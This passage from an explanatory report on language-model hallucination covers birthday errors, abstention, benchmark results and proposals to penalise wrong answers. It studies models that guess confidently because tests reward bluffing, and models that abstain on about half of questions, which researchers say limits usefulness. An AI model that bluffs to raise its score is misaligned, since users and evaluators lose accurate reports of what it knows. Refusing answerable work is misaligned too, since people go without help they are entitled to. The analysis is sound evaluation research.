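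The trial also doesn't measure how often assistants get birthdays wrong, because three answers about one man amount to a single observation of the population. Measuring an error rate of about 20% to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require asking about roughly 1,000 people. Comparing the result with the theorem would also require choosing those people in proportion to how often the source mentions their birthdays, and asking a base model. The chatbots in both trials had been through post-training, so even a large sample of their answers wouldn't test the floor.

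### Larger tests of what models know about people and things

*Can I understand what I create?* (2024) used birth dates on a larger scale, but to test whether models agree with their own answers. The researchers gave each model a date and asked it to name a celebrity born on that day. In a separate run, they asked the same model whether that celebrity was born on that day. Over 100 dates, the models were usually consistent.

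This measures whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. A model that wrongly places a singer's birthday on 4 May can name her in the first run, confirm the date in the second and pass. A model that answers yes to everything would also pass. And because the model picks the celebrity, it can name only people who appear often in its training data, so the test provides little evidence about obscure ones. Sun and colleagues' comparison of popular and obscure entities, described earlier, is more useful for that, although it covers many kinds of fact besides birthdays.

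*KGHaluBench* (2026) separates knowledge from willingness to answer. It takes its questions from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. One step in the grading compares each response with a description of the entity and sorts it as aligned with the description, hallucinated or abstained. Two small open models tied on the first category:

| | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained |
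|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Gemma hallucinated almost twice as often as Llama, although it recognized just as many of the entities. Models with similar knowledge can therefore have very different error rates, so the frequency of facts in an assistant's training text is not enough on its own to determine its error rate.

In the same test, GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. The researchers think abstaining this often severely limits a model's usefulness, and suggest that a model that abstains should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

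### How post-training moves a model off the floor

A base model answers birthday questions with a date about as often as its sources do, which is most of the time. Post-training can reward other responses, but it doesn't supply the missing birthdays unless developers happen to include them in the new data. When a birthday is unseen, post-training can usefully teach the model only to abstain or to look the date up. If 20% of questions concern unseen birthdays and the model learns to abstain on three quarters of those, its errors on them fall from about 20% of all questions to about 5%.

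This makes the model miscalibrated in the theorems' sense, because "I don't know" rarely appears in its sources. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 charts, mentioned earlier, show an early example. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs with high ratings) and less so afterwards.

The questions had no "I don't know" option, so the charts can't show whether GPT-4 had become better at admitting ignorance. A model can stop matching the probabilities in its training data by abstaining, which we want, or by putting all its probability on one wrong date. Which it does depends on the behavior that post-training rewards.

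Some of the success of post-training is also unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several common methods reduce conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. Models produce these because many people have written them down, so they are nearly the opposite of singletons. A developer could greatly reduce them without changing how the model answers questions about an obscure person's birthday.

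Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new information lowered hallucination rates at first but raised them later. One plausible explanation is that training a model to state facts it hasn't stored also trains it to answer other questions when it lacks the facts.

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some sign of whether it knows the answer, and there is a good deal of evidence that such signs exist. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", as evidence that a model's answers and internal activity help predict whether it is right. The controlled experiments with invented biographies, described earlier, also found that models were less confident about people who weren't in the training data.

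Another sign is whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. A program that asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and returned an answer only if at least two matched, would have abstained. If a model guesses evenly among the 365 dates, this check lets a guess through less than 1% of the time. But the check works only to the extent that the model's guesses vary, so it would never catch a model that always outputs "1 January".

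A model that has less knowledge can find it easier to recognize its limits. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues imagine asking a question in Māori to a small model with no Māori. That model can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. An assistant may therefore have more trouble with birthdays it has partly learned than with those it has never encountered.

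### Why assistants still guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing, even if they have some idea of when they are doing so, because of how tests are scored. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Over 1,000 unseen birthdays, a model that always guesses gets about three right and 997 wrong, yet it outscores a model that always abstains and makes no errors.

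In a review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its marking guide may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models do at least some of the marking in four of the ten, including WildBench, so a confident bluff may sometimes pass as correct.

The earlier SimpleQA results show how few correct answers guessing can add. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 2 more right than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong. If the two models knew about the same amount, only about 4% of o4-mini's extra answers were right. o4-mini would still rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard.

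This explanation is convincing about the incentive to guess, but it's less clear how much of the guessing it accounts for. A gain of three points in a thousand is too small for a developer to notice. The gain is much larger for partly learned facts, where a guess might be right 30% or 60% of the time. Perhaps models learn to answer in those cases and then also answer questions about birthdays they haven't learned at all. The natural way to find out would be to train the same model under two marking schemes, but the 2025 paper argues from incentives and doesn't include such an experiment. On its website, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

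Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the stated threshold. For a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for 0.75 it is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the second case, but its own formula gives 3.) Here are the expected scores for a blind guess at a birthday and for a date that a model half remembers and has a 60% chance of getting right:

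| | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess, p = 1/365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| Half-remembered date, p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes a blind guess at a birthday worse than abstaining, so blind guessing is a bad idea under either penalty. The threshold matters only for a half-remembered date, which is worth giving at 0.5 but not at 0.75.

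This works only if the model's confidence is about right. If it assigns 60% confidence to a date it has made up, it will answer at the 0.5 threshold and nearly always be wrong. New marking rules can remove the reward for low-confidence guesses. They can't by themselves make the model's confidence more accurate, but they would give developers a reason to work on that.

Several national exams in India use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold openly, since otherwise the right level of caution is unclear and no single model will do best under every unstated penalty. They want this rule added to the tests developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, because a model that does well on a separate hallucination test but scores below its competitors on every other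 test will still look worse overall.

### Results for current assistants

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses nearly this kind of marking. Its score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and ignores abstentions, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. The instructions, as reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but they don't state the threshold.

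The original test has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote them from authoritative sources. One asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The year is arbitrary, much like a birthday, although anyone who knows roughly when Redding was writing can narrow it down to a few decades. None of the models can search the web, so the test measures what they can recall.

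Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. On 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%.

Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, an Italian news article, reports a hallucination rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% matches GPT-5.5's wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't get right, not of all its answers. Artificial Analysis gives the model an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it was wrong on 37% of all questions, which is 86% of the 43% it didn't get right.

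The same arithmetic gives the shares for other models from whichever two scores are public. Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026, so the table says which version each row is for:

| | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
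| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%. The row for Opus 4.7 combines Money.it's hallucination rate with the published net score of 26, and assumes that both are for the same setting.)

Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, has the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54. It failed to answer about 41% of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only about 5%. So a current assistant without search can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer, even specialist ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%, which means it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. It isn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions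 correctly.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1. Compared with Carbon, it got about 9 more questions in every 100 right and 17 more wrong. If the two models knew the same things, Fable's extra answers were right about a third of the time, which is too seldom to be worth it when a wrong answer costs a point. The ranking depends on the penalty:

| | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
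|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The last column is a recalculation and is probably a little unfair to Fable 5.1. The models weren't told that a wrong answer would lose three points, and they might have abstained more often if they had been told.

Later results on the same version of the test don't support Money.it's conclusion in the spring that leading models were becoming more confident without becoming more reliable. The best net score rose from 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. The most accurate model in the spring, GPT-5.5, was wrong on 37% of the questions. By September the most accurate model was Fable 5.1, which was wrong on 24%.

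Ranking models by hallucination rate alone gives some odd results. The lowest rate on the original test in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that small presumably can't answer most of the questions correctly, so it must decline nearly all of those. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. This fits the point about Māori, but it doesn't show that a small model is good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

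Questions in a public test can end up in training data. Version 1.1 has both public and private questions, and across 86 models the net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991, so there is little sign that models have memorized the public answers. Scores on version 1.1 aren't comparable with scores on the original because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

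Developers also publish their own results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web version of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, includes the model's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. The model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, but Mythos Preview's result resembles Fable 5.1's, with high accuracy, few abstentions and roughly a quarter of the answers wrong.

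Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025 that some of the strongest models had reached nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, which makes it less useful for comparing them. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had earlier reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before answering, declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and suggested that reasoning might help a model recognize what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of questions. Even if reasoning helps a model notice that it doesn't know an answer, whether it says so seems to depend on its training.

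The writers chose the questions, as in the older trivia tests, so these figures cannot confirm or refute the floor. But the low error rates of the two Gemini models fit the argument that the floor holds for base models and that post-training can take an assistant below it.

### What search changes

When an assistant has a search tool, it matters less whether a birthday was in its training data. If the sister's obituary is online, the assistant can read the date there even if it retained nothing from training. It can also look up her brother's birthday if the date has since appeared on a web page. The title of Kalai's dissertation would be easy to find, because library catalogs normally list dissertation titles.

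Search helps much less with people whose birthdays aren't online. Suppose 20% of questions concern birthdays the model didn't see in training, and search finds the date for 70% of those. If the assistant guesses at the rest, it will still be wrong on about 6% of all questions. Because many people share a name, it can also find the wrong person and report somebody else's birthday. Search also won't reliably help with a question like how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", where the model has to count.

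Halluhard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, compared the same models with and without search. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the test starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model then asks two follow-up questions about each. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 53.8% and 38.2%. Search reduced Claude's rate more, so the benefit depends on how well a model uses what it finds.

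For research questions, the test also separated two kinds of error. One is to cite a source that doesn't exist, like the invented dissertation titles. The other is to make a claim that the cited source doesn't support. These are the error rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

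Search removed 82% of the first kind and 65% of the second. The Decoder writes that the second kind fell much less, which is true in relative terms, but it fell further in percentage points because it started much higher. It is still about four times as common as the first. An assistant with search can evidently find a real document and then add details that aren't in it, which is a different failure from not knowing a fact.

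These rates are far higher than those on AA-Omniscience partly because the answers are long. The researchers found that models that reasoned more wrote even longer, more detailed answers. Both models have had several successors. The rates aren't reliable estimates for questions with one-word answers or for current assistants.

A press report quoted in Instapundit's *STILL A FEW BUGS LEFT IN THE SYSTEM* describes Oumi's test of short answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2.5 and 91% after Google moved to Gemini 3. The report applies the remaining 9% to all Google searches and estimates tens of millions of wrong answers a day. This estimate is valid only if people's searches are as hard as the test questions and every response that wasn't right was a wrong answer rather than an abstention.
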